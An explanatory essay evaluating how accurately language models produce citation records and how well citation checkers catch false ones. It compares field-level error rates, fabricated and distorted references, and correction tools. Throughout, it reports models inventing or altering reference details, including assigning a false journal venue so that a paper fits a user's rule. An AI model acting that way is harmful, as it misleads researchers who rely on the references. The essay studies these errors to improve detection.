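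*CiteAudit* reports a perfect detection rate for its own system, which is hard to reconcile with the prompt published for the system's final decision. The prompt instructs the model to accept a reference when the title and authors match, and to tolerate reasonable differences in venue and year. If the model followed these instructions literally, it would accept the relocated Autoformer reference and many of the 500 references with errors in other details.

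A reference checker has to tolerate small differences in text. When exact text matching replaced the final judgment, the system still caught every false reference in the manuscripts. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 86.1 to 22.5 per cent, because it also flagged real references that contained abbreviations or small typing errors.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, report results for each field. They altered one field in each of 1,156 real references and left the others alone. For venue errors, they replaced the true conference or journal with a plausible wrong one, much like the change to Autoformer. They then compared three chatbots with CiteTracer, their own system, which checks each field against scholarly databases and web pages. These are the percentages of altered references for which each system identified the right kind of error:

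| Altered field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90.5 | 75.0 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Authors | 88.9 | 54.5 | 25.8 | 99.0 |
| Venue | 92.4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 99.5 |
| Year | 98.5 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 95.4 |
| Identifier | 98.5 | 99.5 | 47.0 | 100.0 |
| Other details, such as pages | 94.0 | 89.8 | 19.3 | 100.0 |

A false venue is therefore not especially hard to detect if the checker looks for it, but many tools don't. Li and colleagues also tested Hallucinator, an open tool that relies on titles and authors, and it flagged 24.5 per cent of the altered references. Only 398 of the 1,156 had a false title or author list, so even a perfect checker of those two fields would have caught 34 per cent.

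CiteTracer wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 correct references (3.3 per cent). In a second test, it caught 929 of 957 false references from papers that two conferences had rejected, but this test included no correct references, so it could not measure false alarms. The false references it caught there averaged 2.24 kinds of error each, which suggests that references with a single false field are harder to catch than typical ones.

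Published records contain mistakes too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record in a major digital library. In 229 of them, the library's copy of the reference was wrong and the printed paper was correct. A checker should therefore show which field disagrees with which source, so that a person can decide which is correct.

A reference checker also needs a way to mark the evidence as inconclusive. Li and colleagues included 271 references with a nickname or spelling variant in an author's name, or with a detail that no database recorded. GPT-5.5 classified 174 of them as false.

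### What a single score hides

Two models can have the same accuracy and still present very different risks. Suppose each returns 100 records that all look like journal articles:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 75 |
| Distorted | 5 | 20 |
| Fabricated | 20 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Apparent compliance** | **100%** | **100%** |
| False records left after a perfect existence check | 5 of 80 (6%) | 20 of 95 (21%) |

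Neither score distinguishes the models, but anyone who plans to check only whether the papers exist should prefer model X.

Niimi's authenticity score has the same weakness. An average of 1 out of 2 could mean that every reference has a wrong detail, or that half are perfect and half are invented. Two of his conditions have almost the same average but very different results:

| Result, out of 250 references | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal |
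|---|---|---|
| **Mean authenticity score** | **1.556** | **1.572** |
| Constraint violations | 33 | 165 |
| Distortions | 27 | 17 |
| Fabrications | 27 | 15 |
| None of these errors | 163 | 53 |

The scores are close because a correctly cited conference paper earns full marks. Someone who needs journal articles would get about three times as many from GPT-5.2, along with more false ones.

A useful report would give separate counts for correct and compliant answers, constraint violations, abstentions, altered records and fabrications. It would include abstentions in the total, because otherwise a model that answers only the easy half of the requests will look more accurate than one that attempts them all. It would also give accuracy for each field and the share of records with no errors. The report should describe an altered record as a real item with a false detail that fits the constraint,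 unless the tester has repeated the request without that constraint. Calling it a distortion would imply that the model knew the right detail.

### What web search leaves uncorrected

Rao and Callison-Burch report errors in much of this detail. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write reference entries for 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. All three models had web search, and each request gave the paper's title and one or two authors. They accepted details that matched any genuine version of a paper, including a preprint.

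There were 2,793 entries and 23,103 fields to assess:

| Label | Meaning | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches a genuine version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | Absent from the entry but present in the published record | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | Overlaps with the true value, such as a shortened author list | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no identifiable source | 1.8% |
| Substituted | Comes from another paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |

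About 62 per cent of the errors were omissions, which are easier to notice than false values. The request set no rule about venues, so the substituted values are not distortions in the strict sense either.

Only 50.9 per cent of entries had every field right. Entries had about 8.3 fields each, and 83.6 per cent of fields were right, so if errors were independent, only 23 per cent of entries would be fully correct (0.836 to the power of 8.3). The actual figure is more than twice as high because errors tend to cluster in the same entries.

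The gaps between models also depend on which measure is used. Gemini got 88.9 per cent of fields right and Claude 80.4 per cent, but their shares of fully correct entries were almost the same (53.6 and 53.0 per cent). GPT-5 got 81.4 per cent of fields right, but only 46.1 per cent of its entries were fully correct.

The models got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 per cent for those published in 2025 or 2026. Page-number accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent for the highly cited papers to 41.4 per cent for the recent ones.

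The models had searched the web for 97.4 per cent of the entries, so the problem wasn't a failure to search. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory. That would explain why the models did better on famous papers, but the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied or recalled a particular value.

The researchers sorted the 1,372 faulty entries by their pattern of errors:

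- 895 (65.2 per cent) had only one or two wrong or missing fields;
- 14 (1.0 per cent) had at least three substituted values, a sign that the model had used the wrong paper's record;
- 463 (33.7 per cent) had three or more errors but fewer than three substitutions.

In one entry, Gemini's only error was giving the pages of a 2012 conference paper as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range was the right length but nine pages too early.

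Rao and Callison-Burch recommend checking the author, venue and year, because these tend to be wrong together when a model has used the wrong record. This is a sensible quick check, and comparing the venue would also catch the relocated Autoformer reference. But the check would miss the shifted page range and many of the other isolated errors, which were far more common in this study.

### Revising entries against published records

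The researchers then tested clibib, a correction tool that retrieves entries from a server that gathers records from publishers and scholarly databases, without using a language model to write the details. They gave each model its original entry and the retrieved one, with instructions to adopt the retrieved details if both described the same paper. The share of correct fields rose from 83.6 to 91.5 per cent, and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the fields that had been correct became wrong or went missing.

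Letting the model search the web and use clibib in the same session worked less well. The average share of correct fields for GPT-5 and Claude rose from 80.9 to 85.3 per cent, but 4.8 per cent of the fields that were already correct got worse. This method corrected 49.2 per cent of missing values and 47.5 per cent of partly correct ones, but only 18.1 per cent of fabricated values and 14.9 per cent of substituted ones. A model that starts with the wrong paper will probably look up the wrong record too.

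Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. In the separate revision step, the program appears to have looked up each paper using the web address, DOI or title stored in the benchmark, whereas in the combined method the model had to find the paper itself. An ordinary user who doesn't have the right identifier may therefore see a smaller improvement than the jump to 78.3 per cent.

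The correction and the marking scheme also overlap somewhat, because both rely heavily on the same server. In the three fields where the researchers had cross-checked records against other databases, the improvement was larger than it was overall. This makes circularity a less likely explanation for the gains, although those databases didn't cover every paper.

The safest way to use a retrieved record is to copy it without having a model rewrite it. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Stefan Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 known papers from incomplete descriptions. When entries were exported directly from a database, 82.7 per cent of results were perfect, compared with 28.2 per cent for web search alone. When Claude consulted the database but wrote the entries itself, it added no false details but left out identifiers, volumes or pages in 36.5 per cent of cases.

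### Matching the remedy to the cause

Retrieval can't resolve a conflict between a true record and the user's rule. A perfect database entry for Autoformer still gives NeurIPS as the venue, which a journals-only rule excludes. Different causes therefore need different remedies:

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer breaks the rule | Loosen the rule or allow a marked exception | Untested for the journal-only request |
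| The model never learned the detail | Retrieve the published record | Good for references |
| The model knows the detail but gives another | Ask for that field separately, without the rule | Indirect, from general-knowledge questions |
| The model has the wrong paper | Compare its main details with the request, then search again | Simple lookup rarely corrects these errors |
| No suitable item or evidence exists | Accept a shorter list or an escape value | Varies greatly between models |

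A user can loosen a rule without accepting worse answers. Someone who asks for journal articles may actually want research that other experts have reviewed. In computer science, asking for peer-reviewed papers instead would let the model list Autoformer under its true venue. If the user does need journal articles, they can ask for "up to ten" instead of exactly ten.

Asking for fewer items may help by itself. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gave 55.2 per cent of titles correctly when asked for five references, but 34.4 per cent when asked for fifteen. Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. The models seem to list the papers they learned best first, so asking for more can lead them to include papers they learned less well.

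To let the model mark exceptions, the schema could replace "journal" with "venue" and add a field for whether the item meets the rule. The model could then list Autoformer under NeurIPS and mark it as a conference paper. Software could remove the exceptions or show them separately, and checking against a list of known journals would catch many wrongly marked items. This schema should work better with models that readily use escape values, as GPT-5.5 did in *PhantomFill*, than with the small models that almost never did.

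Checking one field at a time takes little work when a model knows the answer. After the model drafts a record, a program can ask for each field again in a new conversation, without the format rule, and flag any answer that conflicts with the draft. If the model never learned a paper's venue, asking again only produces another guess, so the program has to consult a published record.

Chen and colleagues also located small sets of neurons linked to errors in particular fields of a reference. Suppressing them made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct more accurate, but this requires access to the model's internal activity.

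### Would visible reasoning help?

Niimi proposes that companies show users the full reasoning behind an answer. He argues that without it, users can't tell whether a distortion has occurred. That is true if distortion means changing a fact the model knew. But users can find out that the venue is false without seeing the reasoning, by checking the published record.

Visible reasoning would be more useful for choosing a remedy. If the reasoning trace gives NeurIPS but the final record gives an IEEE journal, the user should change the rule or the format. If the trace gives the IEEE journal from the start, better retrieval is more promising. A program could look for conflicts between the trace and the record, which would be more practical than asking people to read pages of reasoning for every reference list.

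Comparing the trace with the answer would miss any change the model made without writing down the true venue. Nobody knows how many of the 59 relabelled papers would have produced a visible conflict between the two. Agreement between them isn't evidence that the venue is right, because a model can repeat the same false journal in both.
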